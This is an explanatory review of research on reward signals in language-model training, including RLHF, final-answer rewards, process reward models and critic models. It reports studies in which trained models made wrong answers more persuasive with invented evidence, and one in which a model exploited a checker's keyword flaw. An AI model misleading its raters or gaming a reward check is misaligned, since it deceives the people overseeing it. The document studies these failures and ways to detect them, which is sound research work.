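If raters reward persuasive mistakes, RLHF might teach a model to make its mistakes more persuasive. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on two tasks. In one, a model answered a question about a long passage by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. In the other, a model wrote a program to solve a coding problem.

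The team trained models with about 7 billion parameters. For the reading task, they used two reward models, one trained on human judgments of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they rewarded the model if its program passed the problem's two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

People then judged answers from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which. The 35 people who judged the reading task had the passage and three minutes per question. The 10 students who judged the programs had ten minutes and could write and run their own tests. The table shows the share of wrong answers they accepted.

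| Task and source of the reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Accuracy barely changed in any of the three cases, although people approved more answers overall. Before RLHF, a model arguing for a wrong answer sometimes switched from defending one option to defending the other. After RLHF, its arguments were more consistent, its fallacies were subtler, and the evidence it invented was more convincing. One evaluator accepted a wrong answer about academic publishing because of statistics the model had made up. Programs became harder to read, and wrong ones often passed every test the evaluators wrote.

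But in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code for Wen's reading experiments and found a serious flaw. The reward models scored answers without access to the passage, so they couldn't check whether the answers were correct. The model being trained received only the beginning of the passage, which by GPT-4o's estimate lacked information needed to answer the question in 86% to 88% of examples. Training under these conditions could teach the model to sound convincing, but not to answer correctly.

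Chandna and colleagues first reproduced the original pattern with the general reward model, in which the reward rose during training while accuracy fell slightly. They then gave both the model and the reward model the full passage, and accuracy rose from 49%, about chance level, to 72%.

They also replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1 and had the model reason before it answered. When they kept these changes but withheld the full passage again, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The full passage therefore made a large difference to accuracy, but the original decline also depended on the older model or its prompts.

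The critique didn't repeat the study with human evaluators, the training with the other reward model, or the programming training. But it found that the code cut off about a third of the programming problems and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read code.

Wen's team replied that they had withheld the passage from the reward model because real raters don't have time to check long sources. They added that cutting long inputs is common in this kind of training, and that they had never told the model to deceive people or directly rewarded it for doing so. Simulating raters' limited time is reasonable, but it doesn't justify hiding the passage from the model that has to answer. The human evaluators had the passage, so they were better informed than the reward model meant to stand in for them.

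The reading results are therefore evidence that training a model against a reward that can't detect errors can make its errors harder for people to detect. They don't show that ordinary RLHF makes models more misleading. The programming result also supports the narrower claim, though the size of the effect is less certain. So does a further experiment by Wen and colleagues, in which models rewarded for actual correctness became more accurate and misled people far less often. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for human feedback can give models an incentive to mislead, but they doubt that this study shows how strong the effect is in practice.

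### Collecting better ratings

Raters need to know the subject well enough to recognize a bad argument. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) notes that annotators may not be experts in every kind of math or coding problem. It reports that reward models improved on every benchmark when trained on verified preferences collected under clear instructions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends expert labels and fact-checking to counter raters' preference for fluent wrong answers. A general education is not enough. In *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025), model-written justifications swayed annotators' judgments of how plausible an answer was, although all of them had at least an undergraduate degree.

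Giving raters more time should help, since they have to redo an argument to check it, but people don't always use their time well. Wen's student programmers spent slightly longer on the programs the model wrote after RLHF and still misjudged more of them, even though they were paid more for correct judgments. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) found that people checking AI suggestions had a weak tendency to leave errors unreported to save work, and that bonuses for the best performers made no meaningful difference. AI critics that point out possible errors could help raters use the same time better.

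Raters also need the sources an answer relies on, and so does the reward model trained on their ratings. But access alone isn't enough. Hosking's crowdworkers missed most factual errors even though they could use Google.

Developers can also ask for separate scores for facts and for argument. The answer that misdates the Wall would then lose points only for its facts, and the argument from decades only for its reasoning, so the developer would know which to correct. But raters have trouble keeping such scores independent. When Hosking and colleagues showed crowdworkers an answer written for a different prompt, the crowdworkers marked it down for factual errors as well as irrelevance, even though an off-topic statement can be true. It may work better to have one group check the facts and another judge only whether the conclusion follows from them.

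The score for argument needs a precise definition. Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, asked native speakers of 11 languages to judge models' solutions to math problems. When a solution was wrong, they also judged whether the model had noticed an important detail and then dropped or misused it. Their agreement with an AI grader, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.932 on whether the answer was correct but only 0.093 on this reasoning error. Pairs of people agreed much better on the error, at 0.659, in cases where the second person reached a definite verdict. The AI grader had used a broader definition. When Beesetty gave it the same instructions as the people, its agreement with the second group of raters rose from 0.147 to 0.636 on the cases it could decide.

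## Rewarding only the final answer: why faulty reasoning survives training

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers uses a program instead of a human rater, so confident wording and flattery don't increase the reward. But the program checks only the final answer, so a bad argument that reaches the right answer gets the same reward as a good one.

### One score for the whole attempt

GRPO, the method that Hu and colleagues modified, compares a model's attempts at the same problem, which are called *rollouts*. It turns each rollout's reward *r* into an *advantage*:

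*A* = (*r* − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

A positive advantage makes the text of a rollout more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at the Moon landing question. Three use sound reasoning and answer 20, a fourth uses the argument from decades and also answers 20, and the other four give wrong answers. If a right answer gets a reward of +1 and a wrong one gets −1, the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. All four right answers get an advantage of +1, so training encourages the argument from decades as much as the sound solutions. A rollout like the fourth, with the right final answer and at least one invalid step, is a *flawed positive*.

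The advantage applies to every word of a rollout, so good steps can also lose credit. An attempt that gets both dates right but then answers 30 gets −1 for every word, including the dates. *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation* (2026) describes a test in which researchers cut off the last 10% of models' reasoning and had the models finish again. Some rollouts that had ended in a right answer now ended in a wrong one, and a substantial fraction of the wrong rollouts now reached a right answer.

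Simple factual questions, such as "In what year did the Berlin Wall open?", avoid this problem because the answer is itself the fact being checked.

### How many right answers contain a flaw

In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how common flawed positives are by having Qwen3-32B check three models' solutions to math problems for invalid steps. It found them in 20% to 40% of the solutions with right answers. The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards based only on the final answer. Its accuracy rose steadily, but the share of its right answers that had flawed reasoning stayed near 30%.

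Rewarding flawed positives also helped early in training. When Ding and colleagues gave them the same reward as wrong answers, the model improved more slowly at first but ended up with a clearly higher score on AIME, an American high-school math competition. Their explanation is that a model that can't yet write sound solutions still learns something from reaching the right answer by a shortcut, but rewarding the shortcut holds it back once it can write sound ones. On hard problems, the model may remain at the earlier stage. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) reports that the reasoning behind right answers was worse on problems the model had rarely solved before training, and that it failed to improve on one group of problems.

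FAPO (Flawed-Aware Policy Optimization) subtracts a penalty from the reward of a flawed positive. With the default penalty of 1, a right answer with sound reasoning gets +1, a right answer with flawed reasoning gets 0, and a wrong answer gets −1. The table shows the resulting advantages for the group of eight above and for a later group in which the model does better.

| Group of eight rollouts | Penalty | Sound | Flawed positive | Wrong |
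|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 sound, 1 flawed, 4 wrong | None | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 sound, 1 flawed, 4 wrong | 1 | +1.21 | +0.13 | −0.94 |
| 5 sound, 1 flawed, 2 wrong | None | +0.58 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 5 sound, 1 flawed, 2 wrong | 1 | +0.73 | −0.44 | −1.60 |

In the first group, the penalty brings the mean reward to −0.125, so the flawed positive's reward of 0 is still slightly above average and training mildly encourages it. In the second group, the mean is 0.375, so training discourages the flawed positive. With a penalty of 1, training switches from encouraging flawed positives to discouraging them when sound rollouts outnumber wrong ones, so the developer doesn't have to decide when to make the switch.

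A person or model still has to find the flaws. Ding and colleagues had Qwen3-32B label the first error in each of a large set of solutions with right answers. They kept a label only when three attempts agreed, then used these labels to train a critic model with 4 billion parameters. The critic received a higher reward the closer its prediction was to the labeled step.

A 32-billion-parameter model trained with this critic averaged 54.8 on six tests, compared with 51.0 under ordinary training. Training took less than 20% longer. A smaller model did better with a stronger penalty than with the default. The stronger penalty began to discourage flawed positives once there was one sound rollout for every two wrong ones.

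The evidence about the reasoning is weaker, because Qwen3-32B both supplied the labels and measured the result. By its count, the share of right answers with flawed reasoning fell from 10.9% to 1.7% on AIME 2025, but only from 45.7% to 42.0% on GPQA, a multiple-choice test where a guess can easily be right. The trained model may partly have learned to avoid whatever Qwen3-32B labels as flawed. People checked 20 right answers from each model on each test and found fewer flaws after FAPO every time (7 instead of 10 on GPQA, for example), but these samples are tiny. The gains in final answers don't depend on Qwen3-32B's judgment.

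Rewarding individual reasoning steps can also backfire. When Ding and colleagues rewarded a model for the proportion of steps before its first error, it began to write only high-confidence steps and skip the rest, and it stopped improving.

### Better chess moves, worse explanations

Chess lets researchers check a model's reasoning without another language model, because a chess engine can evaluate both what the model writes about a position and the move it chooses. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, first trained two 8-billion-parameter models on 10,000 demonstrations in a fixed format. Each demonstration considered three candidate moves, noted captures and checks, gave the likely continuation and the chance of winning, and then picked a move. The team then trained the models with GRPO on chess puzzles, rewarding only the quality of the move.

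The models went from finding the best move in about 21% of positions to about 54%, but their analysis got much worse. The table shows the results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, including those for the remedy described below.

| Training | Average error in claimed win rates | Choices that match the model's own win rates | Engine's top moves that the model considered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 0.346 | 97.8% | 22.6% |
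| Then rewards for the move only | 0.732 | 31.2% | 38.5% |
| Then rewards for the move and the analysis | 0.286 | 98.5% | 50.8% |

The first two measures correspond to the two kinds of error. A wrong win rate is closer to a factual error, and choosing a move that the model's own analysis ranks below another is a reasoning error. Rewarding only the move made both worse. The model's win-rate error rose by 112%, and nearly 70% of its choices contradicted its own figures. In the other model, Qwen3-8B, the win-rate error rose by 46%, but 72.1% of its choices still matched its figures.

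In the remedy, *verifiable process supervision*, a simple program uses the fixed format to pick out each claim, then checks it against the rules of chess or the engine's analysis. Each type of claim gets a score from 0 to 1. The reward combines these scores with the reward for the move, and gives more weight to the types of claim that the model gets wrong most. If a model averages 0.9 on captures and 0.4 on win rates, win rates count for more because the model has more room to improve on them. Models trained this way chose moves about as well as those trained on moves alone.

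Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern in grade-school math with a much smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B. Rewarding only the answer raised accuracy from 44.6% to 76.0% and the share of correct arithmetic claims slightly, from 63.8% to 65.8%. But the share of solutions whose final answer matched the conclusion of their reasoning fell from 82.1% to 62.1%. Rewarding the steps as well brought that share to 88.9% and the share of correct arithmetic claims to 90.5%, with no loss of accuracy.

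### Rewarding checked proofs

Logic problems offer a stricter check, because Lean can decide whether a conclusion follows. In *VeriLogic*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models to decide whether a statement is true, false or undetermined given a set of premises. The model writes an argument for the statement, an argument against it, and an argument that the premises don't settle it. Lean checks the proofs in the first two.

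One reward, for the final answer and format, applies to the whole response. Each argument also gets its own reward, which affects only that argument's text. Training can therefore penalize a bad argument even when the final answer is right, or reward a good one when the answer is wrong.

VeriLogic beat the strongest rival method by an average of 1.83 points on Qwen3-8B, 6.39 on Qwen3-4B and 5.00 on Llama-3.1-8B. The Qwen3-8B results show that most of this gain didn't come from the rewards for individual arguments.

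| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original problems, no extra training | 80.70% |
| Problems translated into Lean | 90.00% |
| Translated, trained with random rewards | 91.94% |
| Translated, trained with one reward for the whole response | 92.70% |
| Translated, with a further reward for each argument | 93.67% |
| The same, with up to three repairs of rejected proofs during the test | 96.53% |

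Translation made the largest difference. Separate rewards for the arguments raised accuracy by 0.97 points, fewer than 20 of the 1,700 test problems. Each reward still has to go to the right argument, since accuracy fell to 72.75% when Chen and colleagues swapped the rewards between the arguments for and against. Accuracy here measures only whether the final answers were correct, not how many had a valid proof.

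*Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) measured the validity of reasoning in small models trained on math with several mixtures of rewards. A mixture of 90% process reward and 10% outcome reward scored highest, but its validity score was only 0.60. In most subjects, researchers can't check reasoning with a chess engine or by translating it into Lean, so they have also compared answer rewards with human labels on individual steps.

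### When the checker is wrong about the answer

A checker can also misjudge the final answer, either by rejecting a right answer (a *false negative*) or by accepting a wrong one (a *false positive*). Rule-based math checkers mostly make false negatives, for instance by rejecting 12/36 when the expected answer is 1/3. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis in which more than 38% of the answers that such a checker rejected were right.

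If these errors are random, they weaken the training signal by a factor of

*J* = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

A checker that accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones has a *J* of 1 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.7, so the model still learns to favor right answers, but more slowly. If *J* is 0, the model learns nothing, and if *J* is negative, it learns to favor wrong answers. Cai and colleagues correct for random errors by replacing the reward *r*, which is 1 or 0 here, with (*r* − false-positive rate) ÷ *J*. In this example, an accepted answer earns 0.9 ÷ 0.7 = 1.29 and a rejected one earns −0.1 ÷ 0.7 = −0.14. A right answer then averages 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1, and a wrong one averages 0, as they would with a perfect checker.

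The correction assumes that the checker's errors don't depend on what the answer contains. The argument from decades violates this assumption, because the checker accepts it every time it reaches 20. Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out in *Checking the Checkers* that a right answer with flawed steps is also a false positive if the reward should reflect valid reasoning.

Zhang (2026) found in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* that repeated false positives can still do little damage in programming tasks. Zhang fixed the main analyses in advance and trained two versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 tasks. One version earned its reward by passing the original tests, about three per task, which accept some wrong programs every time. The other had to pass a different set of about 105 tests per task.

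After 400 training steps, the model trained with the stricter tests scored only 0.20 points higher on new tasks, and the data ruled out a gap above 0.75 points with 95% confidence. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points. They rewarded 2,821 programs that failed the stricter tests, and Zhang found real bugs in about 48% of these. But the share of wrongly rewarded programs was as high at the start of training as at the end, and the untrained model already made the same mistakes. The weak tests seem to have rewarded errors the model already made without introducing new ones. The result could differ for larger models or longer training.

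Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies and concluded that the structure of a checker's errors matters more than their rate. In one study, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on a set of competition problems, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. In another, the checker wrongly accepted answers that contained the keyword "python". The model learned to exploit this, and its real accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a clean checker. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues that training is robust to erroneous rewards when a model judges each answer against a list of criteria.

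Much of the reassuring evidence comes from one family of models. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the same competition problems by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards, but did little for other families or made them worse. If Qwen models improve under almost any reward, tests on them will understate the harm from bad rewards. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, collapsed when 30% of the rewards were reversed.

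### The case that answer rewards favor sound reasoning

The flawed positive in the group of eight gets an advantage of +1, and the four wrong rollouts each get −1. If those four also contain unsound reasoning, the five unsound rollouts average (1 − 4) ÷ 5 = −0.6, while the sound ones average +1. In that case, training discourages unsound reasoning on average, even though it rewards one instance.

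Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, turn this into a theorem. (They are a different team from the Wen group that studied misleading answers.) Let *p* be the share of rollouts with sound reasoning, α the chance that sound reasoning gives the right answer, β the chance that unsound reasoning does, and σ the standard deviation of the rewards, here 1 or 0. In a large group, the average advantages are

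sound reasoning: (1 − *p*)(α − β) ÷ σ

unsound reasoning: −*p*(α − β) ÷ σ

If α is greater than β, the first is positive and the second is negative, so sound reasoning becomes more common. In the example, *p* is 3/8, α is 1, β is 1/5 and σ is 0.5, which again gives +1 and −0.6.

The result depends on α being greater than β for the question. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this condition can fail when a habit from pretraining happens to give right answers, and they suggest human feedback as one way to deal with such cases. Varied questions should also help. The argument from decades gives the right answer for 1969 and 1989, but it gives 20 instead of 28 for 1961 and 1989, so training on that second question would penalize it.

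Even if unsound reasoning gets a negative advantage on average, a particular mistake that nearly always leads to the right answer gets a positive one whenever the group contains some failures.

To test the theory, Wen and colleagues modified a common measure called *Pass@K*, the chance that at least one of *K* attempts has the right answer. Their version, *CoT-Pass@K*, counts an attempt only if its steps are also correct. If two of the eight Moon landing rollouts are drawn at random, *Pass@2* is 79% and *CoT-Pass@2* is 64%.

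The change matters because earlier work had found that, with enough attempts, an untrained model matches or beats one trained on answer rewards. This suggested that training only makes a model quicker to find solutions it could already produce. Wen and colleagues found the same when they counted only right answers. When they also required sound steps, the trained version of Qwen2.5-32B stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025, even with 1,024 attempts. The difference was less clear on two easier tests, and the trained version showed no improvement on a fourth, which includes many physics problems.

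They also repeated the training and tracked the share of right answers that had sound reasoning. This share rose from the first steps, but slowly. By step 180, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly almost every time, yet a substantial fraction of the solutions still contained flaws.

Wen and colleagues used a model with only 8 billion parameters to judge the steps, and models often accept flawed solutions when the answer is right. They had it check each solution several times and inspected some of the hardest cases by hand. Missed flaws would still distort the comparison if the judge missed more of them in the trained model's solutions. This could happen if a weak judge mistook steps that fit together for a valid solution. *Local Coherence or Global Validity?* (2025) found that answer rewards made the steps in solutions to grade-school problems fit together better,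 and it warns that such steps can still fail to add up to a valid solution.

### How both sides could be right

Part of the disagreement is about what to count. Suppose training raises a model's accuracy from 40% to 80%, while 30% of its right answers still rest on flawed reasoning, as in Ding's experiment. Sound solutions rise from 28% of all attempts to 56%, so training has favored sound reasoning, as the theorem predicts. But right answers with flawed reasoning also double, from 12% of attempts to 24%, and any given right answer is as likely as before to rest on a bad argument.

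The findings still conflict. Ding and colleagues found that the share of correct answers with flawed reasoning stayed steady, while Wen and colleagues found that it fell slowly. Both teams used the same collection of training problems, but their models differed in size and so did their judges.

Answer rewards also provide less information as a model improves. If all eight rollouts reach the right answer, they receive identical rewards and each has an advantage of zero, even if three contain flawed reasoning. This could be why flaws persisted on the easier questions. With FAPO's penalty, those three would each have an advantage of −1.29.

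In the chess result, the answer may not depend on the written steps. If a model can pick a good move whatever it writes about win rates, bad analysis doesn't make its move worse, and α is hardly greater than β. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) found that models could solve many of its tasks without a chain of thought, and that rewarding answers generally didn't make them depend more on the written reasoning. The exceptions were tasks on which accuracy rose by more than 50 points, compared with about 30 in Kim's experiments.

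In a good test, researchers would train several families of models on problems with formal proofs, reward only the final answer, and check the proofs with Lean at regular intervals without affecting the reward. They would report valid proofs as a share of all attempts and as a share of right answers, separately for easy and hard problems. They would also change a step partway through a solution to see whether the answer changed. If the share of right answers with valid proofs kept rising, more training that rewards only the answer might be enough. If it leveled off, as it did in Ding's run, developers would have to reward the steps as well.

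## Human feedback on steps, written critiques and planted errors

To reward sound steps, a developer needs examples of sound and unsound ones. People can label the steps of a solution, write out what is wrong with it, or deliberately put an error into a correct solution. This work takes expert time, so developers have handed as much of it as they can to models.

### How people label steps

The best-known collection of step labels comes from OpenAI. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had a GPT-4 model solve competition math problems with one step per line, and hired people to label each step. A step was positive if it was correct and made progress, neutral if it was correct but made no progress, and negative otherwise. Labelers could see the correct final answer but not a worked solution that might have biased them toward one method. In nearly all the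 data, they stopped at the first negative step.

One problem asks for the numerator of a fraction that equals 2/5 and whose denominator is 7 less than 3 times the numerator. The answer is 14. The table shows an invented solution with a mistake in its fourth step, the labels it would get, and made-up scores.

| Step | Label | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Call the numerator *x*, so the denominator is 3*x* − 7 | Positive | 0.99 |
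| *x*/(3*x* − 7) = 2/5 | Positive | 0.98 |
| 5*x* = 2(3*x* − 7) | Positive | 0.97 |
| 5*x* = 6*x* − 7 | Negative | 0.08 |
| *x* = 7 | None, because the labeler has stopped | 0.30 |

The scores come from a process reward model, a language model that developers fine-tune to predict the label at the end of each step. Each score is the model's estimate of the chance that the step is correct. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the step scores to get one score for the whole solution, here about 0.02. If the fourth step had correctly read 5*x* = 6*x* − 14, and the last two steps had scored 0.95 and 0.96, the product would have been 0.86. Lightman and colleagues also tried the lowest step score, which doesn't penalize long solutions as multiplying does, but multiplying worked best. A developer can use the solution's score to pick the best of many solutions, or as a reward in reinforcement learning.

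A negative label shows where a solution first goes wrong, but not why. Labelers would mark a false date and a wrong subtraction the same way. They would mark the argument from decades as negative only if they noticed its gap, which a labeler who already knows the answer is 20 might miss.

### What step feedback improved

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) had already compared the two kinds of feedback at DeepMind in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, using grade-school math and a 70-billion-parameter model. They trained one version on whether its final answers were right and another to imitate worked solutions. The two versions got similar shares of final answers wrong, 23.5% and 22.3% respectively. But when people checked solutions with right answers, they found a wrong step in 19.8% of those from the first version and 11.4% of those from the second.

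These error rates are rough. People checked 200 solutions per model, and the first rate could be anywhere from 7.9% to 31.7%, depending on whether one rater or both had to object. Some of the errors were a matter of wording. In one solution, a man changes his face mask twice on each of three daily outings, and the model correctly worked out that he uses 12 masks in two days. The solution counted as flawed because it included the phrase "goes out 6 face masks every day".

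Neither version was trained on step labels. The team used those labels when it trained reward models to choose among 96 attempts at each problem by the version trained to imitate worked solutions.

| How the team chose among 96 attempts | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reward model trained on final answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
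| Reward model trained on step labels | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The reward model trained on final answers did almost as well as the one trained on step labels. Its judgments agreed with people's step labels 85% of the time, but with the answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a correct step is easier to learn than working out the answer. They warn that this may not hold outside math, because a wrong step in a math problem seldom leads to the right answer, whereas bad behavior elsewhere can lead to good ratings.

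The reward models also helped decide when to abstain. When the model declined to answer the 30% of problems where its chosen solution scored lowest, its error rate on the rest fell from 14.1% to 2.7%. Abstaining can therefore reduce reasoning errors as well as factual ones, if something can score the steps.

Lightman and colleagues used harder problems than the DeepMind study and far more labels, about 800,000 on 75,000 solutions, compared with fewer than 10,000 labels. Before starting the main work, labelers had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of a set of test questions. They mostly labeled solutions that had a wrong answer but a high score from the current process reward model, since these were sure to contain an error the model had missed. In smaller experiments, one label on a solution chosen this way was as useful as about 2.6 labels on randomly chosen solutions. But this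 selection also meant that only 14.2% of the labeled solutions had a right answer, so the dataset contains few examples of bad reasoning that reaches the right answer, an error that process reward models often miss.

The resulting model picked a solution with the right answer for 78.2% of 500 test problems. On newer exam questions in math, physics and chemistry, it did so 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers and 61.3% for a majority vote. The comparison between the two reward models wasn't fair, because they had learned from different solutions and the one trained on final answers had about ten times as many.

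For a fair comparison, Lightman and colleagues trained smaller reward models on identical solutions and changed only the feedback. Human labels would have cost too much, so the large process reward model labeled the solutions instead. Labeling each step gave the best results at every dataset size, followed by labeling each whole solution as sound or unsound, and then by checking only the final answer. The team attributes the difference between the last two methods to solutions that reach the right answer through wrong steps, which a final-answer check accepts.

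All of these results measure how often a reward model picks a solution with the right final answer. The team didn't use its reward models to train the model that wrote the solutions, and it didn't report how often the chosen solutions were sound throughout. The DeepMind study is smaller and noisier but gives more direct evidence that feedback on steps reduces reasoning errors.

### Labels without labelers

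Developers soon found a way to label steps without people. They cut a solution off after a given step, have a model finish it many times, and record how often the final answer is right. *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier* (2024) uses that percentage as the step's score instead of labeling the step right or wrong. Suppose a model has written both correct dates in the Moon landing problem, and seven of eight completions reach 20. The step scores 88%. If the model then writes "1989 − 1969 = 30", and only one of the eight completions from there corrects the mistake, that step scores 13%.

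This method measures whether a model can still reach the right answer after a step, not whether the step is valid. The argument from decades would score 100%, because it has already reached the right answer, 20, and every completion would repeat it. A good first step on a hard problem can score close to zero if the model doesn't know how to continue. The scores also depend on which model finishes the solution, since a strong model can recover from mistakes that a weak one can't.

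*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that using such percentages directly as rewards can also train a model to choose the wrong approach, and that rewarding the change in the chance of success avoids the problem. For example, suppose a model always takes a familiar route that works 60% of the time. A less familiar route always works if the model takes the right second step, but the model rarely finds that step, so its chance of success after the first step of that route is only 10%.

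| Route | Chance after first step | Chance after second step | Total reward from chances | Total reward from changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 60% | 60% | 1.2 | 0 |
| Unfamiliar, with the right second step | 10% | 100% | 1.1 | +0.4 |

Adding up the chances of success favors the familiar route, but adding up the changes in those chances, starting from the model's usual 60%, favors the other route, which is better. *AutoPSV* (2024) uses a similar change to label steps. It trains a model on final answers to estimate the chance of success from a partial solution, then marks the first step where that estimate drops too far as the first error. The estimate still wouldn't drop at the argument from decades.

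Checks on automatic labels give mixed results. In *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026), people checked 450 labels on steps in writing software tests and corrected 46, about 10%. *PRO-Step* (2026) used a model to label the steps of systems that search for documents before answering. When a more advanced model audited those labels, agreement (Cohen's kappa) was 0.82 for steps that gave an answer, 0.52 for searches and only 0.12 for reasoning steps. This fits the view that reasoning is harder to judge, but the reasoning label depended on whether a step added "new useful information", which is more subjective than whether the step was valid. Reasoning steps also made up only 10% of the audit.

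*LeanPRM* (2026) gets its step labels from the proof checker Lean and uses them to train a model that reads proofs in ordinary language. The labels don't depend on whether a solution reaches the right answer, so they avoid the main bias of the completion method. However, this approach requires translating the steps into Lean first.

### Rewarding the steps before the first error

A process reward model gives a step a score such as 0.7, but nobody knows what the score ought to be. Where a solution first goes wrong is a clearer question. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Save the Good Prefix*, therefore use a process reward model only to find the first error in attempts with wrong answers. (This is not the Liu group that proposed a definition of hallucination.)

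Of the 3,000 wrong attempts the team examined, 88% began with at least one correct step. On average, the first 34% of the steps were correct. Ordinary training on final answers penalizes these correct steps along with the rest.

Their method, *Verifiable Prefix Policy Optimization* (VPPO), gives a reward of 1 to every step of an attempt with a right answer. In an attempt with a wrong answer, the steps before the first error get a smaller reward, α, and the rest get 0. The method then subtracts the group's average reward from each step's reward. Suppose α is 0.5 and each wrong attempt is correct for the first half of its length. A wrong attempt then averages 0.25, and the advantages for groups of eight are as follows.

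| Group of eight attempts | Right attempts | Wrong attempts, before the error | Wrong attempts, from the error on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 right, 4 wrong | +0.375 | −0.125 | −0.625 |
| 8 wrong | None | +0.25 | −0.25 |

In the first group, the sound steps still get a slight penalty. For more capable models, Liu and colleagues got better results by setting such negative values to zero. As the second group shows, when all eight answers are wrong, training on final answers teaches the model nothing, but VPPO can still train it to keep the sound steps.

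On several math tests, VPPO beat both training on final answers alone and earlier methods that used process reward models. On 8 of 30 competition problems, a model failed all 32 attempts but succeeded at least once when it continued from the correct opening of a failed attempt. However, the model made 32 new attempts from each opening, so some of those successes could have come from the extra attempts rather than from the opening.

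The method does not correct bad reasoning that reaches the right answer, because every step of a right attempt gets full credit. FAPO, by Ding and colleagues, would complement it by penalizing such flawed positives. Both methods depend on a model to find errors, and *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* points out that a process reward model is itself learned, so training can exploit its mistakes as it can those of an ordinary reward model.

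### Writing out what is wrong

A written critique locates an error and explains it. Someone can then check whether the error is real, which is often easier than finding it. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), a team at OpenAI trained a GPT-4 model called CriticGPT to critique code. The model quotes a piece of the code and comments on what may be wrong with it. The team used RLHF, but had contractors rate critiques of answers instead of the answers themselves.

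The team compared CriticGPT's critiques with those of contractors, who reported a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each critique. Raters preferred CriticGPT's critique in 63% of comparisons on code with errors that ChatGPT had made by itself. The contractors wrote fewer comments and sometimes didn't know the software libraries involved.

CriticGPT's critiques also included more imaginary problems, and more trivial ones, than people's critiques did. Longer critiques were more likely to include both the real bug and an imaginary one. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments and deleted or edited the bad ones caught about as many problems as CriticGPT did alone, with fewer false alarms. Their critiques were also much more complete than those of contractors working without help.

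McAleese and colleagues then ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers, mostly not code, that a contractor had rated as flawless. When it reported a problem, they asked another person to review the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the problem made the answer substantially worse. Without critiques, a second contractor gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The two figures have different bases, because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem. But they show that human raters had approved many answers with serious problems, and that a critic could help find them.

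Critics helped less where errors were hardest to see. The team gave contractors two solutions to a difficult programming contest problem, one that passed its tests and one that failed, and asked which was right. The contractors had 20 minutes and couldn't run the code. Critiques made no significant difference. ChatGPT had needed many attempts to solve these problems, whereas the critic had only one attempt at each critique. The team did not test whether RLHF with critics produces better models, because running the whole process with and without them would have been too expensive.

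### Checking the grader

A critic can reach the right verdict for a bad reason. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, ran into this when they trained a model to grade mathematical proofs. Experts scored each proof 1 if it was complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it had minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it had a fatal flaw. The grader listed the problems it found and gave a score of its own, and its reward was

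1 − |grader's score − expert's score|

Suppose an expert scores a proof 0.5 because it skips a case, and the grader also scores it 0.5 but cites a division by zero that isn't there. The grader still gets the full reward of 1.

To prevent this, experts also scored the quality of the grader's reports, and the team trained another model, the *meta-verifier*, to check whether each reported problem exists and justifies the score. Multiplying the original reward by the meta-verifier's score lowers the reward for the imaginary division by zero from 1 to 0. After this training, the average quality of the grader's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores were as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier also measured that quality, so part of the rise could come from the grader learning what the meta-verifier scores highly.

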